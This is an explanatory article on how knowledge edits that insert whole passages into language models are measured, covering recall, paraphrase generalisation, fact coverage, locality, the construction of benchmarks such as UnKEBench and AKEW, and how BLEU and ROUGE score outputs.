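# Measuring whether a language model has learned a passage of text: recall, rewording and coverage of single facts

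## What does it mean to put a passage into a language model, and what would count as success?

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's weights so that it gives new information, without retraining the whole model. Early work dealt almost entirely with single facts, such as who holds an office. Since about 2024, many researchers have turned to whole passages of free text, such as a biography, a company announcement or the description of a book. It is easy to check whether an edit worked when it concerns a single fact, but much less obvious what to check when it concerns a passage.

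### What an edit changes

A language model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text x of n tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model generates text by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The weights are the numbers that turn the preceding tokens into the next prediction. Most models in recent editing experiments have seven to nine billion weights. Training adjusts the weights over a vast amount of text so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in that text.

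After the words "The capital of France is", a language model puts a high probability on "Paris". We can observe this behaviour, but the weights contain no entry for the capital of France. Saying that a model knows a fact is shorthand for this sort of behaviour over some range of ways of bringing the fact up. Researchers choose how wide that range has to be, and their choices differ.

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so its knowledge can go out of date. One remedy is fine-tuning, which continues the training on further text, usually a large body of examples meant to give the model a new skill or teach it a new field. Editing has the narrower aim of adding one item of information, or a batch of them, while leaving everything else unchanged. The two differ more in aim than in method. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, found that ordinary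 fine-tuning with well-chosen settings beat the best purpose-built passage editors. When they edited many passages at once, fine-tuning's average lead widened from 6.78 to 10.80 percent as the batches grew.

One can also put the new text in the prompt, ahead of the question, without changing the weights. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Editing Large Language Models*, count this as a kind of editing. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, call it akin to "cheating", because the model only has to do reading comprehension. In their experiments, a model with the passage in its prompt scored 94.60 out of 100 on questions about single facts, while the best method that changed the weights scored 42.49. The objection is fair if one wants to know what the weights hold, but the prompt score is still useful because it shows that the model can answer these questions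 with the passage in view, so badly made questions cannot explain the edited model's low score.

Most published scores for passages come from a few kinds of editor. Fine-tuning trains the model's existing weights on the passage, while LoRA freezes those weights and trains small added matrices. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT find the layers that matter for a fact and change weights there. UnKE, by Deng and colleagues, adapts this approach to passages by changing a whole layer of the network instead of one component of it. AnyEdit also adapts it, but splits the passage into chunks and edits them into the model one after another.

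### One fact, three tests

The older setting represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an edit to the triple (United States, President of, Donald Trump) that replaces the object with Joe Biden. Yao and colleagues set out three tests for such an edit. Here, f is the model before the edit, f′ is the model after it, x is the edit prompt and y′ is the new answer.

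Reliability is the share of edits for which the edited model's most probable answer to x is the new one, argmax f′(y | x) = y′. Generalisation is the same share measured on rewordings of x, such as "Who is the current president of the US?" Locality is the share of unrelated prompts z on which the model's answer stays the same, f′(z) = f(z). For example, the model should still name Emmanuel Macron as the president of France. Locality compares the edited model with the old one, not with the truth, so a model that was wrong about France before the edit passes if it gives the same wrong answer afterwards.

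One needs all three numbers, because a method can score well on two tests and fail the third. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on made-up facts from the CounterFact dataset, changing only the part of the network that ROME would edit. Reliability was 99.90 percent and generalisation 97.53, but locality was 1.02, meaning that nearly every unrelated answer had changed as well. ROME scored 99.80, 86.63 and 93.61 on the same facts. The three tests are still in use. *KLOD* (2026) reports 99.92 for reliability, 87.92 for generalisation and 78.50 for locality, for its own editor on the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the question-answering dataset ZsRE. For triples, getting the model to give the new answer to the original prompt is close to a solved problem, but methods still differ on the other two tests.

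Generalisation scores depend on how much the rewordings differ from the original question. Several studies made their rewordings by back-translation (translating a question into another language and back), but Yao and colleagues point out that this often changes only a word or two. For a harder test, they replaced the subject of the question with an alias or a synonym. On the model GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME had scored 95.49 and 85.45 on the usual rewordings of two datasets, but it scored 44.57 with aliases.

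Researchers have also scored the three tests in slightly different ways. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) checks the new answer token by token, and for locality it checks whether the model's earlier prediction is among the top five after the edit. These rules differ in strictness, but each compares a very short string with a model's predictions, so nobody has to decide what an answer means.

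### A passage about *The Firm*

Deng and colleagues give two reasons for working with prose instead of triples, even though triples are more convenient. The first is that about 80 percent of real-world knowledge is unstructured, but this figure comes from a 2016 article on mining software repositories and is weak evidence. The second reason is better: people who ask a model a question often want an explanation, and a triple can only supply a name. News also tends to arrive as prose. An announcement that one company has bought another may give the new owner, the incoming chief executive and the changed reporting lines, and nobody marks which of these a user will later ask about.

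Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, print a small example of an edit passage, the free text that is to go into the model. It has three sentences and 59 words, and it describes John Grisham's novel *The Firm*. The first sentence gives the author, the year and the kind of book. The second tells the plot, in which a young lawyer joins a respected law firm in Memphis and finds out that it breaks the law. The third reads "The genre of The Firm is based upon suspense and mystery." The passage comes with five sub-questions, short questions that each ask for one fact:

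| What the sub-question asks for | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Author | John Grisham |
| Year of publication | 1991 |
| Genre | Suspense and mystery |
| Main character | Mitch McDeere |
| What happens after he joins the firm | He discovers its illegal activities |

The passage comes from UnKEBench, a collection of a thousand texts that Deng and colleagues built. Each text has an edit question, which the editor pairs with the text during the edit, and a reworded version of that question. For *The Firm*, both questions ask about genre and plot. Liu and colleagues keep both for testing but use a bare instruction during the edit, "Introduce the novel The Firm by John Grisham," so the model sees neither question until the test.

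The passage is a flawed example in two ways. First, nearly everything in it is true of the real novel, so an unedited model may well name Grisham. Benchmark builders try to avoid this by using counterfactual passages, which contradict what the model has already learned, so that a right answer has to come from the edit. UnKEBench aims for such passages, but only the odd last sentence of this one seems to contradict anything. Second, the passage's first sentence calls the book a legal thriller, but a strict scorer would mark "legal thriller" wrong because it doesn't match the expected genre.

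Exact match, the way one would score a triple, is too strict for a recitation of the passage. Suppose the edited model gets each of the 59 words right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It then reproduces the whole passage with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55 percent, so it would fail almost half the time. It would often fail for slips that do not matter, because writing "book" for "novel" counts as much as writing 1981 for 1991. An answer that begins "Grisham's 1991 thriller is about a lawyer called Mitch McDeere" also fails, although it already contains three of the five facts.

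The obvious fix is to give partial credit, which could be based on the number of shared words, the similarity in overall meaning, or the number of facts kept. These methods can give different results. The version with the wrong year shares 58 of its 59 words with the passage but loses one fact in five. The loose version may keep every fact, even though it shares few word sequences with the passage.

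There are three things to find out about the edited model. The first, usually called passage recall, is whether it can recite the passage when asked the edit question. The second, usually called paraphrase generalisation, is whether it can do so when the question is worded differently. These two come directly from reliability and generalisation in the triple setting. The third, fact coverage, is the share of the single facts in the passage that the model can state when asked about each. It has no counterpart in the triple setting, where the answer is the fact, so a model that passes the reliability test has stated it. But a model edited with a passage may produce "John Grisham" as the tenth and eleventh words of a recitation and still fail to produce the name when asked who wrote the book.

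This can happen. UnKE, the editor that scored 42.49 on single facts, reproduces the passages in the same benchmark nearly word for word.

Locality means much the same for passages as for triples, but there are more kinds of unrelated knowledge to check. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* tests locality on Wikipedia documents close to the edited topic, randomly chosen documents far from that topic, and ordinary triples.

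### Learning the text, or learning what it says

Researchers also disagree about what the task is. Deng and colleagues define it as "directly editing unstructured text", so the model should learn the passage itself, and the first thing to measure is whether the model reproduces the passage. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, start from a single fact and treat the text as a more natural way of delivering it. In one of their examples, a short biography of Rishi Sunak replaces the triple (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). The biography also gives his nationality and date of birth, but they test only whether the model knows who heads the government.

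AKEW presents the same target fact as either a triple or a paragraph, so it can measure how much using prose lowers the success rate, and the drop is large. On the CounterFact part of the benchmark, LoRA put the fact into GPT-J in 85.95 percent of cases when the edit was a triple and in 17.85 percent when it was a paragraph. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 90.87 and 5.85 percent. When the new information was in the prompt instead of the weights, Mistral 7B's success rate fell only from 95.18 to 75.25 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the complexity of texts that carry many facts at once. It may also be partly because a triple, unlike a paragraph, usually goes into the model in almost the same words that later test it.

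The definition of an edit also determines which editing methods can be tested. Wu and colleagues left ROME and MEMIT out of the text condition because, they said, these methods need a marked subject, relation and object. Deng and colleagues define an edit as a question with a long answer, and they ran both methods after some adaptation.

The two definitions can score the same model differently on the passage about *The Firm*. Under AKEW's, one might pick the triple (The Firm, author, John Grisham), edit the model with the passage and ask who wrote the book. A model that names Grisham gets full marks, even if it cannot recall the year, the lawyer or the plot. This is in effect fact coverage with a sample of one fact per passage. It does not test recitation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test rewordings or unrelated facts either. Under the other definition, the model should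 learn the text itself, so a model that recites all 59 words gets full marks for recall, whether or not it can name the author when asked. Deng and colleagues saw this problem and added separately scored sub-questions to UnKEBench, but most of the scores in their main comparison of editors still measure how closely the output resembles the passage.

Studies that use the same benchmark can define success differently. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the texts of AKEW and scores the model's answers by their resemblance to the passage, under the original question and a reworded one. A 2024 result on AKEW and a 2026 one may therefore be barely comparable. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses UnFine, a dataset that adds questions about individual facts to the texts of both benchmarks, and reports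 recall of the whole passage and of its single facts. Reporting both seems sounder, since we can't know in advance what people will ask about a passage.

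## How are the passages and test questions made?

Few passages of real prose come with ready-made test questions, so language models wrote the questions for the main benchmarks, and usually the passages too. This makes it easy to produce a thousand test items, but it also leaves patterns in them, some of which affect what a high score means.

### Building UnKEBench

Deng and colleagues took the 1,000 passages of UnKEBench from ConflictQA, an earlier benchmark that sets what a language model remembers against texts that contradict it. Using such counterfactual passages only partly prevents a model from answering correctly from its training rather than from the edit. A text that contradicts one model's memory may agree with another's, and may even be true. It may also contradict the model on only one point. In the passage about *The Firm*, the odd sentence about the genre comes last. A passage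 about a politician named George Rankin ends similarly: "It is clear that George Rankin's occupation is that of a political figure." Both passages read as if the writer set out to argue for one answer and then added other details around it. A model may already know those other details.

For each passage, gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, did three jobs. It wrote the question that best fitted the text, which became the edit question. It reworded that question. Then it wrote short question-and-answer pairs about the "knowledge entities" in the text, which became the sub-questions. Deng and colleagues print the results for the Rankin passage, which has 85 words:

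| Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Edit question: "What is George Rankin's occupation?" | The whole passage |
| Reworded question: "What does George Rankin do for a living?" | The whole passage |
| Sub-question on how long he has been in politics | Over a decade |
| Sub-question on the political positions he has held | City council member and state representative |
| Sub-question on the causes he has advocated | Environmental protection and social justice |
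| Sub-question on his occupation | A political figure |

Deng and colleagues then ran a series of automatic checks, and in most cases had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite whatever failed. The simplest check removed samples that contained leftover labels such as "Question:".

Another check compared the edit question with the passage using an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with related content get similar vectors. The similarity between question and passage had to be at least 0.8. This rules out questions that belong to another passage or stray from the subject. It does not show that answering the question requires the whole passage, because a question about any prominent part of a text will also have a vector similar to that of the text.

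The edit question and its rewording had to reach a similarity of 0.9. Without such a check, gpt-3.5-turbo might have produced a question with a different meaning, and an editor would then seem to generalise badly because of a faulty question. But the threshold also removes the rewordings that would make the test hard. In a typical pair from *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the original question is "What is John Mayne's background and experience in journalism?" and the reworded one is "Can you provide information about John Mayne's journalism background and experience?" The rewording keeps every content word of the original. The Rankin pair is better, since "do for a living" replaces "occupation", but the rewording is still the same short request.

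An unedited model gives much the same kind of answer to UnKEBench's edit questions and to their rewordings, which indicates that the rewordings are close to the originals. Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of the unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct with the UnKEBench passages using sentence-embedding cosine, the similarity of the two texts' vectors (here out of 100). The model scored 63.18 with the edit questions and 62.73 with the rewordings. On the CounterFact part of AKEW, which did not go through this filter, it scored 64.03 with the original questions and 40.20 with the reworded ones. Some of the drop in editing methods' scores on the reworded CounterFact questions therefore comes from the questions themselves. On UnKEBench, a good score for paraphrase generalisation may only show that the model tolerates mild rephrasing.

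Deng and colleagues also checked that the names and other entities in every question and short answer occurred in the passage. This catches people or places that gpt-3.5-turbo added from memory, but it misses wrong links between two people who both appear in the text. The check also tends to exclude aliases, because a question that uses a nickname absent from the passage would fail. Yao and colleagues had found that aliases were among the hardest rewordings for single-fact editors, so UnKEBench leaves out a useful test.

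Every sub-question had to have an answer of at most 15 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. The limit stops gpt-3.5-turbo from answering with a long stretch of the passage, and it makes marking easier. But a chain of events or a two-step reason rarely fits into a dozen words, so the sub-questions tend to ask for names, dates and short lists. Deng and colleagues report extensive checks by hand, but not how many items they rejected.

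### A short question with an 85-word answer

Suppose someone asks the edited model what George Rankin's occupation is, and it answers "He is a politician." This is correct and is the answer most people would want, but UnKEBench gives it a poor score for recall because it compares the answer with all 85 words of the passage. Copying the relevant part of the last sentence, "George Rankin's occupation is that of a political figure," would still produce only 9 of those words. To get full marks, the answer must also include details the question didn't ask for: his two terms on the city council, the causes he supports and the news outlets that quote him.

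An edit of this kind therefore teaches the model the facts and also an odd habit of answering short questions by reciting text. High recall shows that the question has become a cue for the text. It is less clear that the model treats the text as an answer to the question, since in the Rankin example it is a bad one. Other items suit the format better. One asks for Charles Strachey's main contributions to British politics and law, and a paragraph is a reasonable reply. Deng and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 edit questions have an answer of a few words. That number would help readers interpret the recall scores. Liu and colleagues avoid the mismatch during the edit by introducing the subject with a bare instruction.

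The sub-questions have a different weakness, which tends to raise scores. The last one about Rankin repeats the edit question, and its answer runs through the whole passage, which uses the words "politics" and "political" four times and also describes him as a council member and a state representative. A model that kept only the gist would get this question right, and so would one that recited the whole passage, if the scorer only looked for the expected phrase somewhere in the output. Another sub-question is about the causes he has advocated, and its answer, "environmental protection and social justice", is close to what anyone would guess about a politician in a text of this type. A model that had learned only that Rankin is in politics might well answer two of the four sub-questions correctly.

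Fact coverage is still useful, but a coverage score needs a baseline. Asking the model the same sub-questions before the edit provides one. UnFine, described below, includes such baselines, and they are far from zero.

### What the other datasets add

AKEW, from Wu and colleagues, has three parts:

| Part | Edits | Average passage length | Who wrote the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 975 | 74 words | ChatGPT |
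| MQuAKE-CF | 436 | 76 words | ChatGPT |
| WikiUpdate | 1,067 | 199 words | Wikipedia contributors |

For the first two parts, Wu and colleagues took a false triple from an existing dataset and told ChatGPT to turn it into a Wikipedia-style paragraph, whether or not it was correct. In their example, the triple is that Iveco, the Italian truck company, produces the iPhone 5. The resulting paragraph describes Iveco's trucks and buses, then the phone's Lightning connector and A6 chip. ChatGPT sometimes wrote a paragraph that didn't match the triple. For example, when given the claim that the United Kingdom is in Asia, it put the country in Europe. Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT compare each paragraph with its triple, then filtered out the mismatches by hand.

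MQuAKE-CF also has 354 questions whose answers follow from an edit without being part of it. For instance, if an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse should change too.

WikiUpdate is built from real changes. Wu and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for triples whose object had changed since April 2021, and used the opening summaries of the matching Wikipedia pages as passages. These passages are closer than those in the other datasets to the announcements and articles that motivate passage editing. However, Wu and colleagues suspect that one of their models, Mistral 7B, had already seen data from after the cut-off date, and any model trained today will have seen far more. Real updates therefore become less useful for testing sooner than counterfactual passages, such as the paragraph about Iveco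 phones.

Each edit in AKEW comes as a bare triple, as a paragraph, and as all the triples ChatGPT can find in that paragraph, about six per edit in the two counterfactual parts and 14 in WikiUpdate. The third form tests whether turning prose back into triples can replace editing with the prose itself. Extraction helps a little. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on the CounterFact part succeeded in 97.33 percent of cases with the original triples, 11.49 percent with extracted triples and 0.07 percent with paragraphs. Extraction can lose the edited fact. One paragraph gives Tamil as the original language of *Stacked*, but none of the five triples extracted from it mentions that. But when Wu and colleagues looked at 100 failed edits by MEMIT, they blamed the extracted triples for only 22 percent and the editing itself for the other 78 percent.

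Wu and colleagues made AKEW to test one fact per passage, so testing whether a model had learned the rest required more questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FABLE*, added them in a collection called UnFine, published in April 2026. They had GPT-4o write five sub-questions for each passage in AKEW's two counterfactual parts, again with answers of at most 15 tokens. They instructed it to cover different facts and not to begin questions with "Who", and they checked by string matching that the answers came from the passage. UnFine also includes the passages and existing sub-questions from UnKEBench.

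For all three sets, GPT-4o then cut each expected answer down to its key phrases, the smallest pieces that still state a fact. For example, "City council member and state representative" becomes two phrases, so a model that names only one of the two offices has half of the answer. Connecting words no longer count in the scoring. The cutting can introduce errors, as in one worked example in the prompt, where "Local and national news outlets" becomes "local news outlets" and "national news outlets". The original answer does not contain "local news outlets" as a continuous string. Wang and colleagues compared the phrases with the answers by string matching, so if the match has to be continuous, a model that gave the original answer word for word would probably be marked as missing that phrase.

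They also measured the unedited models' hit rate, which is the share of an expected answer's key phrases that occur word for word in the model's output, averaged over the questions. Before any edit, Llama3-8B-Instruct had a hit rate of 5.00 percent on the UnKEBench questions, 20.22 percent on the CounterFact ones and 25.88 percent on those from MQuAKE-CF. The last two rates, which are AKEW's, may be higher because some of the sub-questions are about true facts. In the Iveco paragraph, only the claim about who made the phone is false, so the model may already know the answer to a sub-question about its connector or chip. Other answers may be easy to guess.

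These baselines affect how to interpret scores after an edit. With the editor UnKE, the same model scored higher on CounterFact (32.64 percent) than on UnKEBench (20.55 percent), but its gain over the untouched model was larger on UnKEBench (15.55 points, against 12.42 on CounterFact).

EditEverything extends the range of texts rather than questions. Jiang and colleagues collected school mathematics problems, Python programs and chemistry problems from existing datasets, and had GPT-4o write news items and poems. The longest entry has 458 tokens. They contrast this with a maximum of 156 tokens in AKEW, but that figure can't include WikiUpdate, whose passages average 199 words. They report that MEMIT and a related editor, AlphaEdit, get much worse once the target text exceeds about 30 tokens. Almost all the passages discussed so far are longer than that.

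The news and poetry were invented using GPT-4o so that no model would already know the texts. The mathematics, code and chemistry have no such safeguard, and a capable model may be able to solve many of these problems without an edit. A score based on resemblance to the target suits poems, because the exact words are the thing to be learned. But it penalises good answers in code and mathematics, where a program with different variable names can work just as well as the original and a solution can reach the right number by another route.

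### Did anything else change?

All the questions so far are about the edited passage. A model that recited the passage about George Rankin in response to every prompt, on any subject, would get full marks for recall and for paraphrase generalisation. Only questions about something else would reveal the problem.

Deng and colleagues included two checks of this kind. For each passage they drew five questions at random from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, and they wrote another set of unrelated questions from Wikipedia facts. Neither check separates the editors well. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 29.78 percent on MMLU before editing, and guessing among the four options gives 25 percent, so the score had little room to fall. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of this model, its answers to the edit questions scored 2.56 out of 100 for similarity to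 the passage, while untouched models of about that size score above 60. The edit had plainly ruined those answers, yet the MMLU score fell by only 0.21 points, and the score on the other unrelated questions fell from 72.01 to 69.82.

In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen tried to provide a better control by adding three test items to each edit in UnKEBench and in the CounterFact part of AKEW. They called the expanded datasets UnKEBench-Loc and AKEW-Loc, which together have 5,925 new items. They left out the rest of AKEW because it has no reworded questions.

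They split Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of roughly 100 words. They then trained a search model on question-answering data and used it to find, for each edit, a block on a closely related subject, excluding any block that contained the same entity-relation pairs as the edit passage. This block is the hardest of the three test items, because an edit about one politician could easily change what the model says about another. They drew the second block at random from outside the hundred most relevant ones. The third item is a short factual question from KnowEdit, a collection made for editing triples.

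As with triples, the study compared the model's outputs before and after the edit, so the unedited model scores 100 by definition. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct with UnKEBench passages, next to its accuracy on MMLU. ROUGE-L measures the words that two outputs share in the same order. FT-UKE and AdaLoRA-UKE are the versions of fine-tuning and of a LoRA variant that did best in the study.

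| Editor | MMLU accuracy | Similarity to old output (embedding cosine) | Similarity to old output (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.18 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| ROME | 63.66 | 78.49 | 47.90 |
| MEMIT | 63.96 | 83.24 | 60.38 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.78 | 84.74 | 63.13 |
| UnKE | 63.28 | 82.30 | 53.90 |
| AnyEdit | 62.56 | 86.24 | 60.24 |
| AdaLoRA-UKE | 62.92 | 85.80 | 56.32 |
| FT-UKE | 63.98 | 81.11 | 50.04 |

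All seven editors appear nearly harmless on MMLU, where the largest loss is 1.62 points. But comparing outputs directly shows that all of them substantially changed what the model produced on unrelated subjects. Which editor does the least damage also depends on the test. AnyEdit has the lowest MMLU accuracy but the highest embedding similarity, while FT-UKE has the highest MMLU accuracy but the second-lowest similarity.

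Xiong, Tan and Chen tried 18 settings on AKEW-Loc to find the best way to fine-tune. One that they rejected trained part of the attention weights in every layer. With it, the edited model's answers to the reworded questions were more similar to the passage than with any other setting, at 86.39 by embedding cosine. On unrelated items, which test locality, their similarity to the old outputs was 13.60. One would expect these scores from a model that gives the passage whatever the question. Without the locality test, this setting would have seemed to generalise best.

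A high locality score means little by itself, since an editor that does nothing gets 100. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* therefore averages recall, paraphrase generalisation and locality into an overall score, but this average can rank an unedited model above edited ones. On UnKEBench-Loc, the untouched Llama3-8B-Instruct has an overall ROUGE-L of 49.06, compared with 45.16 for ROME, 39.58 for MEMIT and 38.63 for AlphaEdit, so it is safer to read the three scores separately.

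It's also hard to know how bad a ROUGE-L of 50 is. After an edit, a model can state the same fact in different words, which lowers the score even though the model has lost no knowledge. The embedding scores in the table are all far higher than the ROUGE-L scores, which suggests that some of the change is only rewording. The short factual questions would give the clearest evidence, because a changed name or date is hard to explain as rewording, but the main comparison pools their scores with those for the much longer Wikipedia blocks.

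## How do overlap and embedding scores turn two texts into a number?

Researchers built ROUGE-L, embedding cosine and similar scores for other work, mainly machine translation and automatic summaries. Each score compares an output with a reference text and gives a number, normally between 0 and 1, which editing papers multiply by 100. The reference is the edit passage when the test is recitation, and the short expected answer when the test is a sub-question.

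One small example shows most of what these scores do:

- Reference: "The Firm was written by John Grisham and published in 1991"
- False output: "The Firm was written by Scott Turow and published in 1991"
- True output: "John Grisham's novel The Firm came out in 1991"

Scott Turow also writes legal thrillers, so the mistake is plausible. A human marker would mark the author wrong in the first output, and both the author and the year right in the second. The counts below ignore capitals and treat "Grisham's" as two words, "Grisham" and "s", as widely used scoring programs do. Counted this way, the reference and the false output have 11 words each, and the true output has 10.

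### BLEU

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU as a cheap stand-in for the people who judged machine translations. If a machine's translation is good, many of its words and phrases should turn up in a human translation of the same text. A run of n consecutive words is an n-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

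pₙ = Σ min(times in output, times in reference) ÷ Σ times in output

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams in the output. Taking the smaller of the two counts, called clipping, keeps an output from scoring well by repetition. For example, every word of the output "Firm Firm Firm Firm" occurs in the reference, so it would have a p₁ of 1 without clipping. Clipping reduces the number of matches from four to one, because "Firm" occurs only once in the reference, so p₁ is 1/4.

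BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP), where c is the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

All four shares are precisions, meaning shares of the output, so without the penalty a model could score well by producing a few words that are likely to match and then stopping.

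| | False output | True output |
|---|---|---|
| Single words (p₁) | 9/11 | 6/10 |
| Word pairs (p₂) | 7/10 | 3/9 |
| Three-word runs (p₃) | 5/9 | 0/8 |
| Four-word runs (p₄) | 3/8 | 0/7 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.90 |
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0 |

The true output scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and one zero factor makes the whole product zero. If we count only runs of up to two words, the false output still scores higher, at 0.76 against 0.40 for the true one.

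Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a whole test set. It adds up the counts over all sentences before dividing, which makes a zero score unlikely. They also allowed for several human translations of each sentence, so a system could get credit for more than one wording. An edit passage has only one reference wording, the passage itself. When people apply BLEU to single texts, they often smooth it by adding a small amount to the zero counts, and the score then depends on the smoothing method.

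This penalty brings the score of a short correct answer, such as "He is a politician", close to zero. Comparing those four words with the 85 words about George Rankin gives a penalty factor of exp(1 − 85/4), which is less than two billionths.

### ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for automatic summaries. A summary should cover what a human summary covers, so Lin started from the other side and asked what share of the reference turns up in the output. This share is recall. Most programs now also compute precision and combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean. If the two texts have m units in common, then

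recall = m/r, precision = m/c, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2m/(c + r)

r and c are the numbers of units in the reference and the output. The units are single words in ROUGE-1 and pairs of adjacent words in ROUGE-2, and both clip matches as BLEU does. In ROUGE-L, m is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

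| | False output: precision, recall and F1 | True output: precision | True output: recall | True output: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 6/10 | 6/11 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-2 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 3/9 | 3/10 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 9/11 = 0.82 | 4/10 | 4/11 | 0.38 |

The false output's precision equals its recall because the output and the reference are the same length. Because of the swapped name, two of the output's words and three of its ten word pairs don't match the reference.

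The true output does worst on the scores that depend on order. It shares six words with the reference ("John", "Grisham", "The", "Firm", "in" and "1991"), but it puts the author before the title and the reference puts the title first. A common subsequence can therefore include "The Firm" or "John Grisham" but not both, so the longest one has four words. If a program keeps "Grisham's" as one word, it no longer matches "Grisham", and ROUGE-1 F1 drops from 0.57 to 0.50.

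The false sentence scores well above the true one on all these measures because it copies more of the reference. The example is somewhat unfair, since it compares a near-copy with a free rewording, and a model that recites a passage well produces near-copies. The scores are more informative for near-copies. Deng and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 98.77 for UnKE, which corresponds to about one missing word in an 85-word passage. But this figure is an average over a thousand passages, so it could come from small errors in most of them or complete failure in a few.

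Lower scores are much harder to interpret. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on UnKEBench, the unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct gets a ROUGE-L of 23.67, although it has never seen the passages. Any two English texts about the same person share words such as "the", "he" and "was", often in the same order.

Programs also differ in how they apply ROUGE-L to texts of several sentences. Some look for one common subsequence across the whole text. Others match each reference sentence separately and combine the matches, following a variant that Lin defined for summaries. If a model recites all three sentences about *The Firm* word for word but in reverse order, the sentence-by-sentence method gives a perfect score, while the whole-text method gives little more than the longest sentence's share of the passage's words.

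The definitions help in checking published tables. ROUGE-L can never exceed ROUGE-1 for the same texts, because every word in a common subsequence is also a shared word. Yet Deng and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 10.29 and a ROUGE-L of 46.50 for a version of UnKE trained without one part of its objective. The entries in that row and the row below it seem to be in the wrong columns. If the figure printed under "Bert-Score" is the BLEU score and the others each shift by one column, the ROUGE-1 becomes 26.69 and the ROUGE-L 24.93, which is possible.

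In their main table, Deng and colleagues report a BLEU of 1.01 for the fully fine-tuned model that broke down, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.92 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.01. With almost no shared word pairs, an unsmoothed BLEU over runs of up to four words should be practically zero. They presumably smoothed it or counted shorter units, in which case their BLEU scores are not comparable with those from elsewhere.

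### Recall and F1 part when the model says too much

Suppose the edited model answers the question of who wrote *The Firm* by reciting the whole 59-word passage. The expected answer is "John Grisham".

| Output | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "John Grisham" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "The Firm was written by the American novelist John Grisham" | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The whole passage | 1.00 | 0.07 |
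| "John Smith" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall gives the recitation full marks because it contains both words of the answer, while F1 gives it 4/61. Full marks seem generous, since a model that recites everything it has about the book hasn't shown that it can pick out the author. But F1 has a worse problem, because it scores the wrong answer "John Smith" above a correct and natural sentence. For short expected answers, F1 largely measures how brief the model's answer is.

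Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, report all three numbers for ROUGE-L, so one can see how far they part in practice. They trained models on the full text of each passage by ordinary fine-tuning, then asked questions about single facts. These are their results on UnKEBench:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, before the edit | 17.01 | 22.91 | 17.49 |
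| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned | 31.54 | 57.30 | 36.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before the edit | 10.42 | 23.98 | 13.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 22.13 | 71.81 | 30.98 |

Fine-tuning worked better on Qwen2.5 than on Llama3 when measured by recall, but worse when measured by F1, because Qwen2.5's outputs were longer relative to the expected answers. For any one answer, recall divided by precision equals c/r, the length of the output divided by the length of the expected answer. The averages suggest that Qwen2.5's outputs after the edit were about three times as long as the expected answers and Llama3's were less than twice as long, though this estimate is rough. Qwen2.5 was also the wordier model before the edit, so its low F1 doesn't show that it was reciting passages.

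The choice between recall and F1 can also change what a study concludes about a method. Zhou and colleagues' own editor, COIN, adds two terms to fine-tuning. One makes the model's predictions depend less on text far back in the passage, and the other limits changes in how the edited layer responds to ordinary text. On the question-and-answer version of AKEW, leaving out the second term raised Qwen2.5's recall from 73.10 to 76.71 but lowered its F1 from 47.51 to 42.63. Recall alone would suggest that the model learned more without that term, but the lower F1 shows that its answers also became less precise.

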